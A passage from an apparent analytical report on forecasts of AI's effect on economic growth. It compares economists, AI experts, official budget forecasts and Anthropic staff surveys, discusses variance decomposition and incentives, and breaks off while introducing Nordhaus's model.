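Respondents also explained their forecasts in writing. Karger and colleagues used AI models to sort these explanations by theme and checked the themes by hand. Asked why such capable AI would add so little to growth, economists most often answered that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. They cited electricity, cars and personal computers, each of which took decades to raise productivity noticeably. One economist noted that the typical manufacturer took 50 years to switch to electricity. Another expected AI to spread faster than earlier technologies because firms can rent it over the internet without installing much equipment.

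Some respondents compared AI's effect on total factor productivity with that of the computer boom of the late 1990s, which brought a few years of faster growth before the old rate returned. Others described a "productivity J-curve". Firms that adopt a new technology first spend heavily on retraining staff and reorganising work. Official statistics don't count the results of this spending as an asset, so they understate productivity at first and overstate it later.

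The economists are treating AI as another general-purpose technology, and their forecasts fit these comparisons well. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that information technology added about 0.65 percentage points to yearly productivity growth in the late 1990s. The economists' forecasts imply a gain from AI of about half that by 2030 and a similar gain by 2050.

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), adds that several economists doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. Some also expected an ageing population, less immigration, trade wars and climate change to offset part of the gain from AI.

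The people with the highest forecasts relied less on past cases. They mostly argued that AI would lead to scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh everything else. One superforecaster did use history, but treated the postwar boom as the minimum AI would achieve, whereas most economists in the survey put it near the maximum. By this forecaster's figures, the US economy grew 5.3% a year from 1949 to 1969, even though a shortage of workers held it back. The forecaster expected AI to remove that shortage, so even slow progress should bring similar growth by 2050, and rapid progress about twice as much.

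### Dividing up the spread

To compare disagreement about AI with disagreement about economics, Karger and colleagues first combined all the economists' forecasts into one distribution. Each economist had given a central forecast and a range, so the distribution includes both individual uncertainty and differences of opinion. They then measured its variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, and split it using the law of total variance:

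Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *S*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *S*])

Here *Y* is growth and *S* is the scenario. The first term is the spread in growth within each scenario, averaged over the scenarios. The second is the spread between the scenarios' average growth rates.

A small example shows how large the second term can be. Suppose there is a 14% chance of rapid progress, which brings 3.3% growth, and that growth is otherwise 2.4%. The average is about 2.5%, and the variance between the two outcomes is

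0.14 × 0.86 × (3.3 − 2.4)² = 0.10

The economists' combined distribution for 2025–2029 has a standard deviation of 1.494 points, or a variance of 2.23. Uncertainty about which AI scenario will occur accounts for about 4% of that variance, and the other 96% would remain even if everyone knew how fast AI would progress.

In the survey itself, the second term is 5.1%. Karger and colleagues then split each term further, into individuals' uncertainty about their own forecasts and the disagreement between individuals.

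| Source of the spread in growth forecasts | Economists, 2025–2029 | Economists, 2045–2049 | AI experts, 2025–2029 | AI experts, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals' uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 79.7% | 65.1% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 14.3% | 31.1% |
| Individuals' uncertainty about which scenario will come | 4.9% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 3.3% |
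| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Most of the spread comes from individual forecasters' uncertainty rather than disagreement between them. The typical economist gave an 80% range of 1% to 4% for growth in 2025–2029, which easily includes most colleagues' central forecasts. The second and fourth rows test Cunningham's claim. Among economists, disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for 16.1% of the spread, and disagreement about AI progress for only 0.3%. The pattern holds for superforecasters and the public, and for the survey's other outcomes, such as unemployment and inequality. Karger and colleagues conclude that the dispute is mainly about economics.

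### Why disagreement about AI counts for so little

Despite the 0.3% figure, the economists disagree about how fast AI will progress. A quarter of them gave slow progress a probability of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. This disagreement has little effect on their growth forecasts because they expect AI to have little effect on growth. If two economists both think rapid progress would add 0.9 points to growth, and one considers it 20 percentage points more likely than the other does, their forecasts will differ by only 0.18 points.

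Disagreement about whether AI progress will be rapid would account for at most 5.1% of the spread, if average growth in each scenario stayed the same. This limit assumes the most extreme disagreement, with 14% of the economists certain of rapid progress and the rest certain that it won't happen. Even then, the share is less than a third of what comes from disagreement about growth within a scenario.

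The method can detect disagreement about AI progress when forecasters expect AI to have a larger effect on growth. In a worked example in the paper, forecaster A gives rapid AI progress a 40% chance and expects it to bring 8% growth, while forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6%. Without rapid progress, A expects 2% growth and B expects 2.4%. Disagreement about AI progress accounts for 11% of the spread in this example, and disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for 3%.

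Cunningham's collection includes AI insiders whose forecasts are far higher than either of these. Suppose an insider gives rapid progress a 60% chance and expects it to bring 15% growth. Assuming growth would be 2.4% without rapid progress, the table shows the average growth forecast for each combination of this insider's beliefs and a typical economist's.

| | Rapid progress has a 14% chance | Rapid progress has a 60% chance |
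|---|---|---|
| It brings 3.3% growth | 2.5% (economist) | 2.9% |
| It brings 15% growth | 4.2% | 10.0% (insider) |

An economist who adopts only the insider's view of AI raises their growth forecast from 2.5% to 2.9%, and one who adopts only the insider's economics raises it to 4.2%. Most of the 7.5-point gap appears only when someone holds both of the insider's views, because the forecast multiplies the chance of rapid progress by its effect. But an insider who adopts only the economist's view of AI drops from 10% to 4.2%. So Cunningham could be right that insiders' forecasts depend heavily on their expectations for AI, while Karger and colleagues are right that economists' forecasts don't.

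### What the scenarios leave open

The survey's dates make it a less direct test of Cunningham's claim than it looks. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth forecast covers 2025 to 2029. Even in the rapid scenario, the AI described might arrive only after that period, so almost anyone should expect a small effect on growth during those years.

The forecasts for 2045–2049 avoid this problem, but the scenarios specify what AI can do only in 2030, which leaves nearly two decades of further progress open. One economist expected AI to reach the level of the rapid scenario by 2050 in every scenario. Another wrote that the state of AI in 2030 would have little bearing on its state in 2050, apart from setting a minimum. If two respondents expect similar growth from any given AI but disagree about progress in the 2030s, the calculation counts this as disagreement about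 economics. Some of the 19.4% for economists and the 31.1% for AI experts must therefore be disagreement about AI, but the survey can't show how much.

Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two respondents could imagine different capabilities under the same rapid-progress scenario, because each scenario combines office work, research and robotics. In their written reasons, respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics. The researchers take this consistency as a sign that the problem is small. But economists who assumed worse robots than the scenario described would also have forecast less growth than it implies.

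The calculation also treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario, because the survey asked for ranges only for rapid progress and for growth overall. This matters less since the economists' median growth forecasts for 2025–2029 were close, at 2.0% with slow progress and 2.6% with moderate progress. Accounting for their wide disagreement about which of the two scenarios is more likely would add only one or two percentage points to the share of the spread that comes from disagreement about AI.

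The final difficulty is that the researchers capped growth at 10% in the combined distributions to stop a few very high forecasts from dominating the variance. A quarter of the AI experts had central forecasts of 10% or more for 2045–2049 under rapid progress, so the cap affected far more than a few outliers. It hides part of their disagreement about growth and makes rapid progress look less important, so it isn't clear which way it shifts the comparison.

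### Differences within each profession

The survey also covered many people from each profession, which the debates and published forecasts could not do. Under rapid progress, the middle half of the economists' growth forecasts for 2045–2049 runs from 3.0% to 4.5%, and the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts runs from 3.1% to 10%. The medians are 3.5% for economists and 5.3% for AI experts. That gap of 1.8 percentage points is smaller than the 6.9-point range across the middle half of the AI experts.

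Among those who answered, 16 economists (24%) and 17 AI experts (36%) expected growth of at least 5% in 2025–2029 if AI progress was rapid. Knowing someone's profession therefore helps only a little in predicting their view.

Respondents who expected fast growth also shared other expectations, whatever their profession, including lower labour force participation. Economists who forecast growth of at least 5% thought that 47% of adults would be in the labour force by 2050 under rapid AI progress, while other economists thought 58% would. For superforecasters the figures were 30% and 59%, although only ten of them were in the fast-growth group.

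People who expect AI to transform the economy are a minority among both economists and AI researchers, and they have more in common with each other than with many of their own colleagues. This fits poorly with the idea that the two professions form opposing camps.

### Who answered

This conclusion depends on who took part. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) finished the survey. They later excluded 26 who didn't meet their criteria. They had hoped to recruit about 50 well-known economists, such as Nobel Prize winners, but recruited only two.

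The economists who answered were younger than those invited and more likely to be European. The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to experienced and North American economists, which lowered the forecast for 2045–2049 under rapid progress from 4.0% to 3.5%. They didn't reweight the AI experts, so part of the gap between the two groups comes from the correction. Weighting can't correct for differences the researchers didn't measure, such as how interested people already were in AI forecasts.

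The small number of people from AI companies is a bigger problem. The researchers sent roughly 2,200 invitations to staff at these companies, and 30 people completed the survey. It paid $100 an hour, which probably doesn't attract many engineers at leading AI companies. Those who answered sound quite different from the industry's public figures. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The survey's AI experts gave a median forecast of about 7% for 2030, even under rapid AI progress.

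Most people in the industry may be less confident than its leaders, or the most confident may not have taken part. Karger and colleagues say their sample may miss the most extreme views. The survey is therefore good evidence that the forecasts of ordinary economists and AI experts overlap, but it provides little evidence about the insiders whose forecasts make the published range so wide.

### What respondents saw

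The survey showed respondents a chart of past US growth next to the question about future growth. Karger and colleagues say this may have drawn forecasts too close to the historical rate. Davidson raised a similar concern about the 2018 survey of growth experts.

Respondents also saw an earlier panel's average answers to a question about the same three scenarios: 30% for slow progress, 48% for moderate and 22% for rapid. The economists' average for moderate progress was 47%. If the earlier averages influenced respondents, the survey understates how much they disagree about AI.

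The earlier question also differed slightly, asking what share of the panel would choose each scenario. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to choose something else, and so answer 75%. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after critics objected to how it presented these answers, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The 2025–2026 survey asked for the probability that each scenario would get the most votes, which is closer to a forecast of AI progress.

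Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, suspects that respondents didn't fully take in the rapid scenario before forecasting its effects. Schubert also doubts that they had thought much about AI and growth, and therefore that they are experts in the way climate scientists are experts on warming. The forecasts lend this some support. In the rapid scenario, AI shortens years of research to months or less, yet the economists expect total factor productivity to grow by only 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, not much faster than after the Second World War.

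People who have thought carefully about AI's effect on growth can still make low forecasts. Clancy had thought about it for years, and he expected a slow transition for many of the same reasons as these economists. Schubert prefers to rely on trends in AI's abilities and in AI companies' revenue, but these are mainly evidence about AI progress and don't show how much economic growth follows from it.

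Yarrow Bouchard, replying to Schubert, objects to such surveys in general because small changes in wording can change the results enormously, in one case by a factor of 750,000. A second survey with other respondents can at least show whether the main results hold up.

### Later panels

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has questioned experts about AI regularly since 2025. In February 2026 it asked a shortened version of the same questions. The new group of economists gave rapid progress a median probability of 20%, compared with 10% in the original survey, but their growth forecast for 2025–2029 was still 2.5%. This is roughly consistent with the economists' own estimates. If rapid progress raises growth by 0.9 percentage points, making it 10 percentage points more likely adds only 0.09 points to expected growth.

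LEAP also included 51 computer scientists, which allows a more direct comparison between the professions.

| Median answer in February 2026 | Economists | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 20% | 15% |
| Growth in 2025–2029 under rapid progress | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Growth in 2045–2049 under rapid progress | 4.0% | 5.5% |

The computer scientists thought rapid progress less likely than the economists did, but expected it to raise growth more. In this sample, the difference between the professions can't come from computer scientists being more optimistic about AI's abilities, at least up to 2030. This is probably the best evidence against Cunningham's explanation, because it compares the two professions directly and doesn't depend on the variance calculation.

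Two months later, LEAP more or less explicitly asked its members to choose a reference class. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, farming at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10.

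LEAP had asked the same question in the summer of 2025. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' most common choice moved from level 7 to level 8. People therefore do change their reference class for AI, but usually only slightly, with three quarters staying within one level of their first answer.

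The average forecast that AI will be about as important as electricity fits growth forecasts of 2.5% to 3%. The 35% chance that AI will be at least as important as farming is harder to reconcile with them, unless panel members expect its effects to come much later than 2040 or not to show up in GDP.

The panel also forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. For this question, AGI meant AI that outperforms very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work, in every occupation, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they would, experts expected this agreement by 2050 and gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2039, while superforecasters expected it by 2047.

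Multiplying 80% by 25% gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. In February, LEAP's experts had given the same 20% chance to the rapid scenario, which also requires capable robots and has a deadline of the end of 2030. These answers are hard to reconcile if respondents took the rapid scenario literally. They probably counted any world closer to that scenario than to the other two. If so, the growth forecasts for "rapid progress" are also for weaker AI than the survey describes, and economists might expect more growth from AI that fully matched the description.

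Expectations for AI may well keep rising. In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a test by METR, an AI testing organisation, that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long they take human experts. When the survey opened in April, the best AI system succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of up to 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Results like this should raise the probability that economists give to rapid progress, but would change their growth forecasts only a little. Based on the original survey, even an economist who became certain of rapid progress would expect growth of only 3.3% for the rest of this decade.

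## Forecasts by governments and AI companies: experience and incentives

The economists in the 2025–2026 survey expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year in 2025–2029. Karger and colleagues compared that figure with nine other forecasts for the same period. Eight were lower, between 1.9% and 2.1%. They came from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the Federal Reserve, the IMF, the OECD, Goldman Sachs, the consultancy Deloitte, the Conference Board (a business research group) and a regular survey of professional forecasters. The ninth, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), was 2.8%.

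Some people at AI companies expect economic growth several times as fast as economists and budget officials expect. The two groups have had different experiences and gain from different forecasts, and either difference could explain part of the gap.

### The forecasts side by side

The official forecasts give little weight to AI in this decade. Goldman Sachs expects AI to add 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth, but only once most firms have adopted it. That is consistent with its forecast for 2025–2029, which is close to the others.

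OMB's higher number isn't an estimate of AI's effect either. By convention, OMB assumes that Congress will pass the president's proposals, whereas CBO assumes that current law will stay in place. The gap of 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points therefore partly reflects different policy assumptions.

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) report several much higher figures in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* They cite Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, who said in the New York Times in February 2026 that AI could push growth to something like 10% to 15% a year. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people on social media to start "pricing in economic doublings" for the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100% a year. The phrase also fits slower growth, since two doublings in a decade require growth of 15% a year and three require 23%.

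Jack Clark, one of Amodei's co-founders at Anthropic, was far more cautious. He told the economist Tyler Cowen in 2025 that his pessimistic case was 3% growth and his optimistic case 5%. He expected one part of the economy to grow extremely fast, but from a small base, while large sectors such as health care adopted AI slowly.

Moll and Imas think yearly growth rates mislead people, so they recommend first asking how much richer the country will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate. Doubling the economy in that time sounds like a big change, but it takes growth of only 4.7% a year. Growth in Amodei's range would make the economy four to eight times as large.

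| Forecaster | Yearly growth | Size of the economy if that rate lasted 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Eight official and private forecasters | About 2% | 1.3 times |
| OMB | 2.8% | 1.5 times |
| Clark | 3–5% | 1.6–2.1 times |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% | 1.8–2.1 times |
| Amodei | 10–15% | 4–8 times |

Moll and Imas give their own figure for the next 10 to 15 years, which they call a reasonable baseline rather than a forecast because the uncertainty is enormous. It is about twice the official rate, so they disagree with the budget offices as well as with Amodei.

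### How incentives affect ordinary growth forecasts

Economists have studied their own profession's motives for decades, using forecasts unrelated to AI. The motives they found push forecasts in different directions.

David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, used a mathematical model, without data, to show why a person might copy others against their own judgment. In the model, two managers decide one after the other whether to invest. Able managers receive useful information and poor ones receive noise, but nobody, including the managers, knows who is which. Able managers tend to agree because they respond to the same facts, so an employer who sees two managers agree thinks better of both. The second manager therefore gains by copying the first, even when their own information points the other way. If the investment fails, the employer blames bad luck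 that even able people couldn't have foreseen. In the same way, an economist who forecasts 2% growth along with everyone else does little damage to their reputation by being wrong.

Some forecasters do better by standing out. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum (1999) assumed that employers pay for accuracy and also for publicity, which goes to whoever comes closest in a given year. A forecaster who gives the consensus figure must share that publicity with many others, so a forecaster can gain by choosing a less likely number that few others have chosen. Laster, Bennett and Geoum tested this on 20 years of US growth forecasts from a monthly survey called Blue Chip Economic Indicators. The average forecast was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters regularly strayed far from it. Independent consultants,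 who need publicity to find clients, strayed more than forecasters at banks and industrial companies.

Owen Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, followed named economists through a yearly survey in Business Week. As they grew older and better established, their forecasts moved further from the consensus and became less accurate. Lamont's explanation is that famous economists have the reputation to risk being wrong alone, while a junior economist may lose their job for it. The data don't rule out other explanations, such as stubbornness or outdated methods.

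Governments tend to forecast too much growth. Jeffrey Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared official forecasts from 33 countries with actual results. On average, governments overestimated growth by 0.4 percentage points one year ahead, 1.1 points two years ahead and 1.8 points three years ahead. The bias was larger during booms and in euro countries, where a rule limits budget deficits and a high growth forecast lets a government appear to comply without cutting spending. Chile avoided the bias by having independent experts supply the key assumptions.

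### Who gains from which forecast

Scharfstein and Stein's model applies most directly to academic economists, who depend on the good opinion of their peers. A forecast of 20% growth could damage an economist's reputation for years before anyone knew whether it was right. In *AI in 2040*, an Epoch AI podcast with AI forecasters, one speaker expected economists to treat a recorded prediction of 10% growth as proof that "these people are insane". This is evidence that AI forecasters expect ridicule from economists, but not that economists are hiding higher forecasts of their own.

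The 2025–2026 survey provides some evidence that economists aren't keeping their forecasts low to conform. It reported only medians and distributions for whole groups and offered prizes for well-explained answers, so an unusual forecast carried little risk. Most of the economists still gave low forecasts, even assuming rapid AI progress. Some gave much higher ones, which suggests that the others could have done so too. Conformity may still have affected which ideas they took seriously before the survey.

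Charles Ferguson, a technology investor who directed the documentary *Inside Job* about the 2008 financial crisis, accuses economists of "tunnel vision" in *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don't Get It* (2026). He thinks they see smoothly adjusting markets everywhere, predict gradual gains and dismiss extreme outcomes, good or bad. He adds that many prominent economists got most of their income from corporate payments in the years before 2008. In 2004, for example, Goldman Sachs persuaded the dean of Columbia Business School to co-author an article arguing that unregulated derivatives made finance safer.

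That history is a good reason to check who pays an economist, but it doesn't explain low forecasts of growth from AI. AI companies and their investors now have the most money to spend on economists, and they would mostly prefer high forecasts. Ferguson has a stake in six AI venture funds and many AI start-ups. He also finds technologists naive and says they are optimistic partly because there is money to be made. His charge that economists trust their models too much is more relevant to growth, but he supports it with past failures in finance and trade policy and doesn't examine any forecast about AI.

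Frankel's data are the best evidence on budget offices. OMB works for the president, and faster growth makes tax cuts and spending look more affordable. CBO works for both parties in Congress, so it has less reason to be optimistic and more reason to stay close to private forecasters. The eight forecasts may cluster near 2% because of herding, or because all eight teams used the same data on the workforce and past productivity. Either way, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent forecasts would be.

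AI company staff have the largest financial stake. Anthropic is now a public company worth $1 trillion, according to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). At that valuation, an employee who owns one hundred-thousandth of the company has $10 million, most of which depends on investors continuing to believe in fast progress. High forecasts also attract recruits and attention, as Laster, Bennett and Geoum's model would predict. They can also make AI more acceptable to the public. Clark has said that taxes from very fast growth could pay to help displaced workers in ways that are "unimaginable today", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026).

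There is little direct evidence that these motives change what staff forecast. Clark and Amodei co-founded the same company and have similar financial reasons to be optimistic, yet the low end of Amodei's forecast range is twice the high end of Clark's. These incentives can't explain that difference, although they could have raised both forecasts.

People who fund or work on AI safety have a different reason to find fast progress plausible, even if they dread it, because their work matters most if AI will soon be powerful. Some also have financial ties to AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, was an early investor in Anthropic, though Nolan describes a bitter split since then between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

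Open Philanthropy paid for much of the research on this question, so its grants provide a rough test of whether funders favour high forecasts. It published Davidson's report, employed Clancy, who is sceptical of explosive growth, and supported Erdil and Besiroglu, who are more confident of it. It also funded Karger and colleagues' survey, in which most economists expected almost no acceleration. A funder that wanted only high forecasts would be unlikely to have chosen this group. But Open Philanthropy's interest in explosive growth explains why so much of the literature is about it.

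### Computers for economists, benchmarks for AI researchers

Experience provides evidence, unlike a motive. Someone who has watched a forecast fail can tell others what they learned.

In 1987 Robert Solow, who won the Nobel prize that year for his theory of growth, wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Companies had been buying computers for decades, yet productivity was growing more slowly than before computers arrived. Economists call this the Solow paradox. US productivity growth did pick up after 1995, from 1.4% to 2.2% a year by Aghion and Bunel's figures, and in 2000 Solow agreed that computers had become visible in the statistics. The faster growth had ended by 2008. Economists who lived through this learned that a technology can be in every office for years before it affects growth, and that it may then add less than one percentage point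 to annual growth for about a decade.

The paradox may now be recurring with AI. In a study described in Import AI, a newsletter that Clark writes, economists at Anthropic, the University of Virginia and the Bank of Canada found that the American "AI economy" was growing by 2,000% a year, and discussed why such growth is hard to see in GDP. Size is part of the explanation, since an industry that makes up 0.01% of the economy can grow by 2,000% in a year and add only 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth.

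Over the same years, AI researchers have seen doubts about their technology proved wrong. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and AI achieved it. A speaker on the Epoch AI podcast made a similar point about the economy, saying that AI was spreading extraordinarily fast and that the expected roadblocks hadn't appeared.

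That last step goes beyond most of the evidence, because one can infer little about adoption from success in mathematics. AI researchers have also misjudged how quickly AI would change a profession. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI methods, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ and train radiologists. Economists' experience is just as incomplete, since none of them has seen a technology that could do most office work on its own.

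### Why insiders might expect too much

Moll and Imas accept most of what AI researchers say about capabilities. They write that the predicted explosion in capabilities is already happening, and cite a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, that OpenAI had published a day earlier. But they don't think this explosion will lead to double-digit economic growth soon, and they offer three explanations for why insiders disagree.

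Moll and Imas's main explanation is that insiders extrapolate from their surroundings to the whole economy. A programmer who now does a week's work in a day can easily imagine the same happening in every job. But programming is unusually easy to automate, and few workers in a hospital or on a building site produce only text on a screen. The second explanation is motivated reasoning: people accept arguments more readily when they like the conclusion. The third is the elegance of growth theory. They show that an undergraduate textbook model produces explosive growth under a few harmless-looking assumptions.

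They then list what would have to be true outside the textbook:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending a large share of their money on the things that AI produces.
- Customers can afford the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- Automated research makes technology improve explosively.

Moll and Imas say that double-digit growth needs all five. The fifth is probably unnecessary for a short burst of growth, since growth in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario passes 15% in 2030 with almost no help from faster research. The first two are more convincing and are much the same bottlenecks Clancy described in 2023.

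No measurement supports any of the three explanations. An economist could also apply the main one in the opposite direction, since professors work in universities, where teaching methods and job security have changed slowly, and that might lead them to expect too little from AI.

### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

In August 2026 Anthropic asked 1,334 of its employees and 10,980 American adults mostly the same questions. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) examined whether people disagree about AI's future capabilities or about how those capabilities will affect the economy.

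| | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| A work task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| AI can do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | More than half |
| Average share of their own work that AI can do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| US growth in 2030, calculated from their answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

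The last two rows come from *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박, 2026), a detailed Korean summary. The staff's 17.1% is slightly higher than the growth rate in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario. An economy growing 17.1% a year doubles in less than four and a half years.

Neither group forecast these growth rates, which again come from the Anthropic Institute's model. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly about growth in 2025–2029, the median forecast was 2.4%, or 3.5% if AI progress was rapid. The two surveys cover different years and different people, but the model probably accounts for some of the difference in growth rates. Many Anthropic employees might also reject the 17.1% figure if they saw it.

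The two groups agreed on more than the table shows. They gave similar answers about what AI can already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was almost equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that staff and the public seem to have similar theories of the labour market but have had different experiences with AI. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the gap between their growth forecasts.

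A second Anthropic study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), describes that experience. It reports that by August 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The company produced more code per person and closed more sales per salesperson. The same employees produced more as they took up new tools, so the gain didn't come only from hiring better people.

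But the study also found that agents now produce more than people can check. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write, and the agents spend 80% of their time waiting for a person to reply (Zhou 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Work*). Anthropic staff have therefore seen strong evidence for both sides. Their output has risen quickly, but human attention already limits it, even at a company with a strong incentive to remove such limits.

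People can also misjudge how much time a tool saves them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) let 16 programmers use AI on some randomly chosen tasks but not on others. Afterwards the programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it. Today's tools are far better, and Wilmers and colleagues' records of output show that the gains at Anthropic are real. But the experiment shows that self-reported time savings, the most important input to the 17.1% figure, can be badly wrong.

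Differences between the two surveys also make the comparison less exact. Anthropic ran the staff survey internally and didn't weight the answers, whereas the polling firm Morning Consult weighted the public's answers to match the population. Members of the public could also answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question, and the researchers excluded those answers. A repeat poll of 7,613 adults in September gave 5.6% instead of 5.4%, so at least the public's figure is stable.

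The staff's 1,334 answers aren't independent of each other either. Amodei leads the company through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks to all staff, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). The reporters describe the result as a "constellation of beliefs". People who already held those beliefs were probably also more likely to apply to work there.

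The survey can't separate the effects of experience from those of incentives, because the Anthropic employees who use AI most intensively also own shares in the company. A better test would be to survey people who work with AI agents all day at firms that don't sell AI. If they gave the same answers as Anthropic's staff, experience would be the more likely explanation.

### Economists who work at AI companies

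Economists at AI companies are trained in economics and also share the daily experience of AI company staff. Anthropic employs Anton Korinek and Peter McCrory, who worked on both the staff survey and the Anthropic Institute's scenarios with Charles Jones.

Anthropic's economists have so far been more cautious in public than Amodei. McCrory called the scenarios "not predetermined" in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). At Harvard in September 2026, McCrory estimated that current models, used as people use them now, could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over the next decade, the top of the range Anthropic had already published. 赵 compares that estimate with the CBO's long-run growth forecast of 1.7% in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*. If working hours didn't change, adding the two would give growth of 3.5%, well above the official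 forecasts but far below 10%.

McCrory also gave economists' usual explanation for delays. He said the length of tasks AI can do alone was doubling every four to seven months, but that firms first have to reorganise their data and give the models the right background information. Working beside AI researchers evidently hasn't made him drop the idea of slow diffusion. His estimate of 1.8 points, however, assumes that AI stops improving, so it is little guide to what he expects from the AI of 2030.

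This check is also weak because the companies chose these economists, who now have some of the same financial incentives as other staff. Korinek had published a scenario with 18% growth before he worked for Anthropic, so the job can't have caused his interest in very fast growth, but that interest may have helped him get the job. A handful of people can't show what the average economist would think after a year at an AI company.

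### When a motive should count

A forecast can be right whatever the forecaster stands to gain. Arnon compared the exposure scores with their definitions and found that Acemoglu had misread them, which anyone can check without knowing Acemoglu's motives. Readers can likewise test the Anthropic Institute's model by changing its inputs and seeing how the results change.

A forecaster's motives matter more when the forecaster gives only a number. Under Bayes' rule, the strength of a prediction as evidence depends on how much more likely the forecaster is to make it if it is true than if it is false. Suppose an AI executive would publicly predict double-digit growth with 90% probability if it were coming, and with 60% probability if it weren't. The prediction is then 1.5 times as likely in the first case, so a listener who had put the chance of double-digit growth at 10% should raise it to about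 14%. If someone with nothing to gain would make the same prediction with probabilities of 60% and 10%, the listener should raise it to 40%. The executive's motive makes the prediction weaker evidence for fast growth, but not evidence against it. Clark's forecast of 3% to 5% deserves some extra attention because he had a financial interest in predicting faster growth.

Motives can also affect a published calculation when the forecaster has to choose between defensible inputs. Aghion and Bunel used one formula with input values they considered possible, and their estimates of AI's effect on annual growth ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points. A forecaster who wanted a particular answer within that range could have reached it without making an error. Readers can best guard against this by looking at the whole range, or at estimates by people with opposite motives.

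With a long enough record, forecasters can measure a bias and subtract it, though the correction is rough. Subtracting the average error Frankel found for forecasts one year ahead from OMB's 2.8% gives 2.4%. Subtracting the error for three years ahead gives 1.0%, which is lower than any of the other forecasts and probably too low. AI companies have no such record, because nearly all of their growth forecasts are for years that haven't happened yet.

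## Tests that do not wait for the outcome: Nordhaus's checks and interest rates

By the 2040s it should be obvious whose growth forecasts were closer. Some theories of fast growth also predict how the economy will change before growth speeds up, so economists can test them earlier. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, searched US statistics for early signs of acceleration. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish looked at interest rates, which should rise as soon as investors expect to become much richer.

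### Nordhaus's model

Nordhaus (2021) asked in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* whether computing could make growth accelerate without limit. He dated the "singularity" to the year growth passes 20%. A January 2017 revision of the paper sets out six tests, using data that end between 2012 and 2015.

In the model, the economy produces everything with labour and "information capital", such as computers and software. Output grows at the rate

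*g*(*Y*) = *s* × *g*(*AK*) + (1 − *s*) × *g*(*L*)

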